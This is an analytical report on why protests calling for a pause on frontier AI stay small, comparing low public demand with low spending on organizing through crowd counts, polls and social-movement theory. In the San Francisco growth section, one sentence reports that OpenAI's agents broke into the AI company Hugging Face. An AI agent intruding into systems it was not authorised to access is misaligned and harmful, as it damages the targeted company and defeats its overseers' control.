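# Why AI protests are small: low public demand or little spending on organizing

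## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Since 2023, a handful of activist groups have held street protests against the development of more powerful AI. They most often demand a pause in the development of more capable frontier AI systems (the most advanced general-purpose models), usually by international agreement. Public opinion seems to be on their side. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that large majorities in polls want AI development slowed, and that 72% of Britons in an Ada Lovelace Institute survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

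Even so, the marches are small. Hundreds of people walked to Downing Street on 21 November 2026, and more than 300 had marched between the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). About two dozen people attended a September rally, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

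Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes most of the groups that recur in this report. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, an international network of local groups, in 2023, and its British group organized the November march. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, runs PauseAI US, which is a separate organization. Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started in 2024, favors civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop the AI Race gave its name to the San Francisco rally, and Pull the Plug is a protest group active in Britain. ControlAI also campaigns against the race to build ever stronger systems, but through advertising and lobbying rather than demonstrations. It persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

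AI protests are small even though many people agree with the protesters. The public may not be ready to act, or the well-funded institutions that work on AI safety may have hardly ever tried to mobilize it. Funding organizers would achieve little if the public is not ready, but it might achieve a lot if the institutions have hardly tried.

### Two arguments

The low-demand explanation rests on a gap between concern and salience. Concern is what people say in a poll when the pollster asks whether an issue worries them. Salience is how high they rank that issue against all others, or whether they name it unprompted. The argument runs:

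1. Concern about AI is wide, but AI ranks low among the issues people care about.
2. Issues of that kind rarely draw crowds.
3. So small protests are what one should expect.

If low public demand explains the small protests, then organizing and money make no difference, and a pause campaign with ten times the staff would still draw only hundreds of marchers. This argument assumes that an issue's salience is fixed before any organizing starts, which is doubtful. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, credits Insulate Britain's road blockades with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. If protest can raise an issue's salience, AI's low rank among public concerns may partly result from how little protest there has been.

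The low-investment explanation is that protests are small because little is spent on organizing. Organizing investment means money and paid staff time spent on recruiting, training and bringing out members of the public. Its opposite, in this argument, is an insider strategy, which means seeking change through research, expert advice, lobbying and jobs in government or companies, without mass participation.

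1. AI safety institutions spent little on organizing.
2. Funders chose this; they had money and put it elsewhere.
3. More spending on organizing would have produced larger protests.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to check because it concerns something that did not happen. The first two could both be true even if the low-demand explanation is correct. A funder who judged the public unready and kept the money for research would have left the same financial records. The first and third premises would be enough to explain small protests, whatever the reason for the low spending. The second is needed to hold the funders responsible, because the low spending would not have been their choice if there had been no competent group to fund.

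Activists have offered versions of both explanations. Elmore has said that her group's protests are small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". This is a claim about low demand, but only among people who are already convinced, who are a tiny part of the population. Felix de Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is broadly popular with Americans and that his organization's job is to turn that popularity into action, which suggests that the shortage is in organizing.

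### Grievances against resources

Sociologists had a version of this dispute long before the AI protests. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the most influential American accounts of social movements, by Ted Gurr, Neil Smelser, and Ralph Turner with Lewis Killian, were grievance theories. In these theories, a movement can form only after people come to feel deprived or wronged and agree on a cause and perhaps a remedy. On this view, a place without a movement probably doesn't have enough shared discontent.

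In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) proposed treating grievance as a secondary factor in social movements, because a number of studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were, or felt, and whether they joined in collective action. They were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with supporters, provided that the movement is well organized and can draw on the power and resources of some established elite group. (The wording comes from Turner and Killian, who thought the assumption extreme.) This became resource mobilization theory, the view that movements grow when money, staff and organization become available.

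Their best example is Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, brought senior citizens together to press for the Medicare bill only after it was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that old people were not complaining about their care. The elderly had needed the money all along, but the organizations appeared when someone with resources wanted them to.

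McCarthy and Zald also drew on a problem described by the economist Mancur Olson. A movement's goal is usually a collective good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped win it, so few people will work for it without prompting. A pause on AI is a very clear example. If it prevented a catastrophe, it would protect the people who stayed home just as much as the people who marched. So even someone who badly wants a pause can have good reason to leave the marching to others, unless an organizer encourages them to come or makes it easy.

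None of this proves the low-investment explanation. The two authors assumed a permanent supply of discontent as a starting point for their theory, which they called partial and based mostly on American organizations of the left. The theory cannot show that discontent about AI is strong enough to produce large protests.

Both explanations fit a scheme by Bert Klandermans, a Dutch social psychologist, who divides protest into demand, supply and mobilization. The *Introduction* to a book on the psychology of protest (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2023) calls this a "market metaphor". Demand is the public's interest in what a movement stands for. *Political demand and supply* (Klandermans and Mayer) divides it into two questions, whether the movement addresses a problem that people worry about and whether there is a need for a movement on it. *Dynamics of Supply* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans,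 2023) defines supply as the opportunities to protest that organizers stage. Mobilization brings demand and supply together.

Demand in that broad sense is close to concern, which is too loose a measure here. Protest demand is the narrower measure of how many people would join a protest if they knew of it and could easily attend. It excludes people who tell pollsters that AI should slow down but have no intention of protesting.

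In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers*, Klandermans and Oegema (1987) used a mass demonstration of the Dutch peace movement to study where people drop out between agreeing with a movement and protesting. They gave four reasons for staying away: no sympathy with the movement, no contact from recruiters, no motivation, and practical barriers. Lack of sympathy or motivation points to low demand, while lack of contact points to too little organizing. Practical barriers fall somewhere between, since money can pay for transport but can't prevent illness. The most direct way to test the two explanations for AI protests would be to ask people who favor a pause but have never marched for one which of these four reasons kept them away.

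The Dutch results partly support each explanation. Only 5% of the people who agreed with the demonstration's aims took part, according to Walgrave and Manssens's review of the study in *The Making of the White March* (2000). No respondent took part without some formal or informal contact with the movement, however convinced they were. The finding about contact is weaker evidence for the investment explanation than it seems, because people who care about a cause also tend to seek out others who do, so the contact may partly be a sign of commitment. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans write that more than half of those who meant to join the demonstration stayed away, whereas most people who meant to sign a petition did sign.

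If 25 million adults in a country favored an AI pause and marched at the Dutch rate of 5%, there would be 1.25 million marchers. A march of 300 is about one supporter in 83,000. The Dutch rate is a high standard, and Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, notes that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. Still, the usual drop-off between agreeing and attending is far too small to explain this gap. Either most of the 25 million hold their opinion very weakly, or hardly anyone has asked them to come.

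### Why turnout alone cannot decide

Turnout, the number of people physically present at a protest, is the easiest thing to observe and says little about its own cause. Imagine two towns, Alder and Birch, each with a march of 300 people. In Alder 400 people are willing to march, and the organizers reach 75% of them. In Birch 30,000 are willing and the organizers reach 1%. (Reaching someone means that the person hears about the march and can get there.) Turnout is protest demand multiplied by the share reached:

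| | Willing to march | Share reached | Turnout | Turnout if twice as many are willing | Turnout if organizers double their reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 400 | 75% | 300 | 600 | 400 at most |
| Birch | 30,000 | 1% | 300 | 600 | 600 |

The marches in Alder and Birch are the same size. In Alder, nearly everyone willing to march already does, so no amount of money would add more than about a hundred people. In Birch, organizers with more money could double the march several times before running out of willing people.

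In the table, doubling the number of willing people doubles the march in both towns, so a march that grows with public worry could be in either Alder or Birch. Doubling the organizers' reach affects the two towns differently, so the useful evidence is how march size changes as organizers reach more people.

The number of people willing to protest depends partly on how many others they expect to come. Klandermans points out that people who expect a small crowd see little use in joining it, so they stay home and the crowd is small. Suppose that 30,000 people in Alder would march if they expected a crowd of 30,000, but only 400 would if they expected 400. While people expect 400, Alder looks like a town without protest demand, and most residents might say in a survey that they wouldn't march, until one large and visible march changes what they expect. Organizers can create demand as well as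 find it. McCarthy and Zald went further, saying that issue entrepreneurs and organizations may define and manufacture grievances.

### Evidence that would separate them

Since a headcount is not enough, the evidence has to come from change over time, from other movements, and from inside the organizations:

- Concern rises and no new money arrives. If turnout then leaps, organizers' budgets were not what held it down. If it stays flat, either the new worry is shallow or there was nobody to do the asking.
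- Money arrives and concern does not change. Growth in turnout favors the low-investment explanation, and a flat line favors low demand. In principle this is the cleanest test. In practice donors tend to open their wallets when an issue is in the news, so the two changes come together.
- Poor movements that grew large. Each one is evidence that a movement can do without much money, at least when the grievance is strong.
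- Rich movements that stayed small. These count for low demand, but only where the money went into grassroots organizing, which means building local groups of ordinary people who act together repeatedly. A large advertising budget is no test of it.
- Volunteers whom a group turns away, or leaves idle, for lack of staff. This is direct evidence of protest demand that nobody is using. The groups have a reason to report it, since they are usually raising funds, so a waiting list or a count of unanswered sign-ups is worth more than a general complaint.

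Belgium's White March shows that a large crowd can gather without an organization behind it. In August 1996 police arrested Marc Dutroux and found the bodies of four murdered girls. Serious errors by the police and the judiciary turned out to have made the crimes possible. On 20 October about 300,000 people, 3% of the population, joined the march in Brussels, which the victims' parents had called. Walgrave and Manssens found no movement organization behind it and no help from unions or parties. They argue that the mass media mobilized people instead. In the five Flemish newspapers they examined, about a third of national and international news coverage went to the case for two and a half months. The White March is therefore strong evidence against the idea that crowds need paid organizers. It is weaker evidence against the idea that somebody has to reach people, because the newspapers did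 that for free. The protest then stopped as suddenly as it had begun. New local committees took three months to hold about a hundred marches, all of them small.

The two explanations can also both be true. Turnout depends on the number of willing people multiplied by the share of them that organizers reach, so a march can be small when both are middling. One explanation may also reinforce the other, if funders see 300 people in the street, conclude that the public does not care, and spend their money on research instead. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, favored a model that added resources, organization and political opportunity to discontent, and he considered group organization the main determinant of how many people a movement could mobilize.

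Protests may also be small because people who favor a pause have no obvious existing network to recruit through, a cause that both arguments leave out. Klandermans writes that movements usually recruit through churches, unions, parties and youth organizations, because these already contain sympathizers and have ways to reach them, and building new networks takes more effort. Some groups that have protested over AI do have such networks, such as Hollywood writers through their union and the neighbors of a planned data center through their neighborhood. But Transformer finds little cohesion between these groups and the researchers who worry about superintelligence.

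A sponsoring party could lend its members and mailing lists, but PauseAI US is wary of anything that would tie the issue to one side. De Simone wants bipartisan messaging because he has watched climate change become polarized in the United States and thinks AI must avoid that "at all costs". The choice is defensible, but his organization must then find and pay for the contacts that a party would have supplied for free.

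## How many people have come to AI protests, 2023 to 2026

Both explanations assume that AI protests are small, and the reported counts support this. The highest count for a single march calling for an AI pause is about 400, in San Francisco in July 2026, though another outlet reported a much lower number for the same march. An organizer in London has claimed 500 people, but that count covered a whole day.

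PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. On 21 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the group and its allies called protests in seven cities, from San Francisco to Melbourne, and advertised them as the largest AI safety protest so far. Another round followed in May 2024, in thirteen countries according to *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). About 20 people attended the London protest.

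Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a few dozen people attended PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in the summer of 2025. Later that year, a few activists went on hunger strike, including Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, outside the DeepMind office (Financial Express, 2026) and Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI outside Anthropic in San Francisco.

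The larger marches all date from 2026. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together in London in February. Trazzi's new group, Stop the AI Race, marched in San Francisco in March and again in July. Trazzi wrote in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that 13 groups were due to take part in the July march. The July counts come from Financial Express and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relies on the San Francisco Chronicle. PauseAI US rallied at the Capitol in April during a conference that sent volunteers from 18 states to lobby Congress, De Simone writes in *A future worth fighting for*.

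In September Stop the AI Race marched to San Francisco's City Hall to ask for a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In November it protested to call for a treaty between the United States and China, according to an AFP report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. A week later PauseAI UK marched in London without Pull the Plug as co-organizer. A News and Yeni Şafak covered the march.

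| Date | City | Organizer | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels | PauseAI | no count found | |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven cities | PauseAI and allies | no count found | |
| May 2024 | London | PauseAI | about 20 | press |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | a few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | about 300 at the peak | estimate in Transformer |
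| | | | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organizer |
| 13 April 2026 | Washington | PauseAI US | close to 100 | De Simone, a speaker and organizer |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
| | | | about 400 | Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | about two dozen | Torrez, for local television |
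| | | | "dozens" | Africanews |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | about 150 | AFP, in La Nación |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | Pause IA | about 100 | its director, in La Nación |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | "hundreds" | A News, Yeni Şafak |

### Why the counts differ

Transformer's figure of 300 for London's February march is a peak count, the largest number of people present at one moment. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is a cumulative count of everyone who came at any point in the day, including to an assembly after the march where people discussed their fears about AI. Both counts could be accurate, but comparing one march's peak with the next march's cumulative total could suggest growth that didn't happen.

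A crowd count in a newspaper may also come from the organizers. On the day of the February march, PauseAI (2026) issued a press release that gave the route and a count of more than 300. In November, A News and Yeni Şafak both repeated these details in almost the same words, so all three counts probably come from one source.

The gaps between organizers' counts and other people's are fairly modest, even though organizers have a reason to count high. Trazzi said nearly 200 people came in March, while *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by one of the speakers at that march, implies about 150. The widest disagreement is between two news outlets over the July march. Four days beforehand, Trazzi expected about 200 people, which fits the lower report better. If the higher report is right, the July march in San Francisco drew more people than London's February peak and is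 the largest march for a pause so far.

Some reports give no usable turnout figure. Turnout at the latest London march is reported only as "hundreds", which could mean 200 or 900. Africanews' *US* (2026) describes a November rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices without giving a number.

When protests are held in many cities on one day, it is also hard to establish how many gatherings took place. La Nación reports that Stop the AI Race organized gatherings in about 20 cities on 14 November. Enikos, a Greek news site that also used AFP's report, wrote only that the movement had announced them, which leaves open whether all of them took place. Uno TV's *Manifestantes piden a EE. UU. y China un tratado* changed the 20 cities to 20 countries, "including Paris, Montreal and Berlin".

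San Francisco and Paris together had about 250 people that day. If 18 other cities had 20 people each, the worldwide total was about 600. If each of them matched Paris, it was about 2,000. The total reaches the thousands only on that second, generous assumption, and even then it would be spread across small rallies in 20 cities.

Not everyone at these marches wants a pause. At the February march, Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors angry that their work was used to train AI, and many people worried about data centers and water. Trazzi quotes an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants in the July march would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". If he is right, 100 to 200 of the July marchers came mainly because of the danger from future AI systems.

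A wider coalition can also put people off. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) says he joined the march in July because he admired the group's single demand, that each major lab's CEO commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. He says he would have stayed home from a march against AI in general.

This distinction will matter for the next large event, a London march that Pull the Plug has called for 5 December 2026. The group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environment among the reasons for the march. People can sign up to march in a climate, trade union or student bloc, and the group is offering buses. A crowd of thousands would easily be the largest in the table, but it would be weak evidence of demand for protests calling for a pause. *Reflections*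 suggests that protests against data centers, or against AI for other reasons, have probably already been larger than any AI safety march.

### How fast the marches have grown

The most impressive growth is in London. Suppose that "a few dozen" in the summer of 2025 means 30 people. Eight months later there were 300, ten times as many. The doubling time is the number of months that passed, divided by the number of doublings:

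doubling time = months × log 2 ÷ log (later count ÷ earlier count)

Growing tenfold in eight months means doubling about every 2.4 months. If the marches had kept growing at this rate, PauseAI UK's next one, nearly nine months later, would have drawn about 3,800 people, but reports put attendance in the hundreds.

The first number in this calculation is soft. An activist who later went through the record put the 2025 crowd nearer to 75 than 30. The table below shows how much the starting count matters, with the February march held at 300:

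| People in summer 2025 | Growth by February 2026 | Doubling time | Expected on 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.5 times | 2.2 months | 4,800 |
| 30 | 10 times | 2.4 months | 3,800 |
| 50 | 6 times | 3.1 months | 2,200 |
| 75 | 4 times | 4.0 months | 1,400 |

The doubling time in the bottom row is nearly twice that in the top row, but every row predicts well over a thousand people at the November march. Reporters don't usually call 1,400 people "hundreds", so the trend doesn't fit the November march, whichever starting count is right.

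PauseAI's own following may still be growing exponentially. PauseAI UK shared the February march with Pull the Plug and estimated that the two groups were there in equal numbers. If only about 150 of the 300 marchers were PauseAI's, that is the fairer number to compare with its other marches. Growth from 75 to 150 is a doubling in eight months, and at that rate about 320 people would come in November. Growth from 30 to 150 would imply about 880. The November reports are too vague to confirm either rate, since both figures count as "hundreds". The split in February is also unclear because many people at the march supported both groups.

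San Francisco is a better test in one respect, because the same group organized all four marches. They drew nearly 200 people in March, between 200 and 400 in July, about two dozen in September and about 150 in November. The November crowd was slightly smaller than the March one, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in between. Tenfold growth over those eight months would have brought about 2,000 people.

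The marches differed in ways that could explain much of this. The September march took place on a Thursday morning at short notice, while about a dozen groups recruited for the July one. The November protest had sister rallies elsewhere, but a rally in Paris or Berlin would not have kept many Californians away. When crowds are this small, turnout depends heavily on who the organizers know. According to *Reflections*, virtually everyone at the march in March personally knew someone else who was going, despite the work put into flyers and promotion. Many of them had not come to PauseAI's earlier protests.

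London's growth looks slower but more believable over a longer period. If 300 people came to the November march, turnout rose fifteenfold in the 30 months from May 2024, doubling about every 7.7 months. If 500 came, it doubled about every 6.5 months. PauseAI UK has described a doubling about every seven months, while warning that the figure is very rough.

But you can calculate a doubling time from any two counts if the second is larger. Growth is exponential only if the turnouts in between also fall near the curve, and they don't. London's turnout was about the same in May 2024 as in late 2023. It then fell in February 2025, when PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, was busy and put far less work into the protest. So Miller was wrong to say, in the press release of February 2026, that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last".

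AI protests have grown since 2023, and London's marches are at least ten times as large as they were in 2024. The counts do not show sustained exponential growth, and none records a march of thousands. Miller's account of the weak protest in February 2025 slightly supports the low-investment explanation, because he says attendance always depends heavily on the work put into organizing. But he is an organizer who raises money for that work.

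### The march on Washington

The largest AI march anyone has proposed would bring 100,000 people to Washington to call for a treaty banning superintelligence. It has not taken place. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Readers can pledge to march on the book's website, but according to its *March to Stop Superintelligence* page, the organizers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge.

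People stay away from a march when they expect a small crowd. The threshold is meant to address this, since a pledge commits people to almost nothing unless the crowd will be huge. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, by the designer of the page, argues for one enormous march over a series of growing ones because people are tired of constant political demands, and many who would travel to Washington once would not do it repeatedly. It adds that a march of 100,000 would show politicians that worry about extinction is not a fringe concern.

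Several readers disagreed. One wanted to start with a march of 10,000, because a first march brings supporters together and gets into the news, which makes the next one larger. He cited the 2011 Moscow protests, where by his figures the first big rally drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and the second about twice that. The designer withdrew an earlier claim that marches of 10,000 would do almost nothing, but argued that building up through smaller marches would cost far more than going straight for a big one. The designer also said that a movement whose first big rally draws 50,000 is not comparable to one that starts with 10,000. Another reader pointed out that the school climate strikes began with one girl, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small protest does harm.

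The page had 711 pledges in early 2026 and 1,056 by 31 May, about 1% of the 100,000 goal. By then, 1,896 people had also signed up to be notified of a march. At 100 new pledges a month, reaching 100,000 would take over 80 years, though pledges would probably come in bursts. MIRI, the research institute that Soares leads, was still asking for pledges in August.

Even so, 1,056 pledges is more than twice the highest count for any AI safety march. Some of the people who pledged have probably marched already, and pledging takes half a minute, so the difference is weak evidence that many willing people have yet to march. More than half of the people who meant to join the Dutch peace demonstration stayed away. If a similar share stayed away here, about 500 would march.

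The shortfall of 99,000 also doesn't show that the public is unwilling to march. The designer wrote in early 2026 that MIRI might later decide to push hard for the march, so the early pledges came without a big campaign. Few people outside the book's readership had much chance to hear about it, and the page's wording, which presents near-certain extinction as what "we believe", may have deterred some who did. One reader who thought the risk was below 50% objected to this wording, though he was still inclined to come.

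## What polls show about concern, priority and willingness to act

The low-demand argument assumes that many people are concerned about AI but rank it low among the issues they care about. Polls from 2025 and 2026 strongly support the claim that concern is widespread, but the claim that AI ranks low was more accurate in 2025 than it is now. By October 2026, about as many American voters called AI very important to their vote as said the same of abortion or guns, and both of those issues have drawn huge protests.

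Agreement, worry, priority and willingness to act are different things, though commentators often treat one poll number as a measure of all four. A person may tell a pollster they agree with slowing AI and then not think about it again that week. Another may often worry about AI but worry more about the rent. Even someone who ranks AI above every other issue may never go to a march.

### Agreement with slowing AI

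Most Americans already wanted to slow AI in 2023, when there was hardly any protest. In a YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution, 72% preferred slowing AI down (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023).

Results since then range from half to about 80%, and much of the difference probably comes from which answers the polls offered. The highest numbers come from questions with only two answers, like those in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and in the Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). Fox asked people to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A careful approach is easy to agree with, and many people who build AI would choose it too.

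Concern about AI's pace tends to be lower in polls that let people answer that the pace is about right. Two examples are Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a poll by AP-NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, summarized in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) also cover questions about pace. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, nearly a third of people were unsure about a slowdown or gave no answer.

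| Date | Pollster | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov, in Axios | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| May 2025 | Axios Harris, in The Daily Beast | US public | Get AI right even if slower, or advance fast? | 77% get it right, 23% advance fast |
| December 2025 | Fox News, in Balara | registered voters | Careful approach or rapid advancement? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
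| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | US public | How fast is AI moving? | 71% too fast |
| September 2026 | poll in Gold | voters | How fast is AI moving? | half say too fast |
| 17–20 September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
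| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slow |

The best-known recent figure, that nearly 8 in 10 Americans favor slowing or stopping AI development, is also the hardest to trace. The betting site Polymarket posted it in the fall of 2026, citing only a "new national poll", and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted the post. The pollster may have been YouGov, which surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely and that they generally wanted to slow it down. If that survey is the source, almost everyone counted in the figure favored slowing AI development rather than stopping it.

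None of these results measures support for a pause, which the protesters demand. A slowdown could mean only a few extra months of safety tests. CBS News also found that most Americans think the country needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. People who think this may still want companies to be more careful, but would find it hard to support a pause by the United States alone. Many of them might support a treaty that also bound China. Support for a pause is probably lower than support for a slowdown, and De Simone's statement that a pause is broadly popular claims more than these polls show.

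### Worry

Worry about AI has grown since 2025, but it may not be much higher than it was in 2023. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and 7 in 10 people expected it to cut jobs. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from the previous April.

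Many people don't have a firm view. When Gallup offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or did not answer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, in which nearly everyone picked a side. Part of the gap between 39% and 57% may be people who lean against AI only when a pollster makes them choose, and they are unlikely to protest.

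The ABC poll also asked about specific dangers. Of those surveyed, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the main reason for PauseAI's marches, but that is still more than 80 million American adults.

Answers to questions about extinction depend heavily on wording. David Shor, whose firm Blue Rose Research polls for Democrats, found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". This is nearly twice the share in the ABC poll, but "somewhat likely" and "could" are much weaker terms than "high risk".

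*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Shor's firm of slanting an earlier report. The report led with the finding that 69% of Americans thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave much less prominence to a near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). It also tested a political ad claiming that AI would probably eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a number that ITIF says has no credible basis. The complaint about the ad is serious if it is right, since opinions people form after hearing a false claim are weak evidence of what they thought before. ITIF is less convincing when it dismisses the superintelligence question as science fiction, because several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

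Anger may matter more for protest than worry does, since angry people usually have someone to blame. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half said they were worried.

### Priority

*Priority Voting* (Hare and Lupton, 2024) compares the two main ways pollsters measure salience. In a rating, people say how important each issue is on its own. In a ranking, they have to put one issue above another.

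The best recent rating of issues is in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, with 44% of registered voters calling it very important to their vote. The economy ranked first with 84%. Ratings like these tend to be high because people can call every issue very important. Adding up the percentages for all 16 issues shows that the average voter called about eight of them very important, so many of the 44% probably care more about several other issues.

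Even so, Pew Research Center put AI close to abortion (46%), gun policy (45%) and climate and the environment (41%), and above race and ethnicity (36%). Those four issues have all produced enormous American marches, though usually in years when they were more prominent, so a middling rank among all voters is a poor reason to expect tiny protests. A few percent of the population can fill a city center, and an average gives little information about how strongly those few percent feel.

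Voters are more divided by party on climate than on AI, which overall averages don't show. Climate is very important to 66% of voters who back Democrats and 15% of those who back Republicans, while AI is very important to 54% and 34%. Climate groups can recruit in places where most people already care a lot. People who care about AI are more evenly spread, so they are probably harder to find.

AI has risen in Shor's issue rankings. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues, using surveys from December 2025, and found that no other issue had gained more importance over the previous year. In September 2026, Shor said that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before. Asked for its new rank, he put it 22nd of 39, about level with crime.

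Ranks on a list that long can be misleading. A rank in the twenties may only mean that the list splits the economy into many entries, such as prices, wages and housing. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports, using data from the same firm, that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion.

AI does much worse when polls ask people to name a single top issue. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked 447 swing voters in May and June 2026 which issue they considered most when choosing a candidate. The New Republic's *Poll* reports that 38% chose the economy, jobs and the cost of living, and 17% chose programs like Social Security and Medicare. Health care came third with 6%, so AI, if it was on the list at all, got no more than about that. Yet a ban on using personal data and AI to set wages or prices was among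 the policies most likely to win these same voters over, which suggests that people can like an AI policy a lot and still decide their vote on something else.

An open question, such as Gallup's on the country's most important problem, is the strictest test because people have to think of the issue themselves. In WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, even the top answer in every wave, "inflation", got only 6.1% to 7.5% when researchers counted only exactly matching words. Gallup groups similar answers, which raises the totals but can hide concern about AI. A translator who fears that software will take her work might answer "jobs", and Gallup would then count her under the economy.

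A group that is more worried about AI can still give it lower priority. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. But in a May 2026 Fox News poll of voters, 69% of those under 30 called regulating AI urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over.

### Willingness to act

None of these results shows how many people would march, donate or contact a representative over AI. Pew's question about voting comes closest, but most people who base their vote on AI would have voted anyway. The pledges to march on Washington measure intention, though mostly among readers of one book.

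Even a good survey about marching would probably overstate how many people would come. Saying yes to a pollster is easy, and people like to think that they act on their beliefs. When they imagine a march, they don't allow for bad weather or a child's birthday. Many people who meant to attend the Dutch peace demonstration didn't go. People who answer political surveys also tend to be more interested in politics than those who decline.

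Some people who say they will vote don't, and election pollsters try to correct for this with likely-voter models, which give less weight to people who resemble past nonvoters. In November 2026 many pollsters overcorrected. Morris (2026), in *Why it matters that 2026 wasn't all turnout*, finds that the polls underestimated Democrats mostly because these models discounted Democrats who said they would turn out, especially young and nonwhite voters. Marching takes far more effort than voting, so this finding doesn't show that people who say they would protest will do it. But past behavior can be a bad guide in an unusual year, and there is very little past behavior to use in predicting turnout at AI protests.

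Ordinary polls are also too small to reliably estimate how many adults would march. A sample as large as AP-NORC's would contain about 21 people who would march if the true share were 1%, and about two if it were 0.1%. A few careless respondents who answer yes to everything would make it hard to tell which share was correct.

That difference is enormous in a big city. A metropolitan area of 9 million people, about the size of London, has around 7 million adults. If 1% of them would march for a pause, protest demand is about 70,000, and a march of 300 contains only one in every 233 of them. Either far fewer than 1% are willing, or hardly any of the willing heard about the march and could get there. The table shows how the answer depends on the share who are willing:

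| Adults willing to march | Number of people | Share of them at a march of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 4% |
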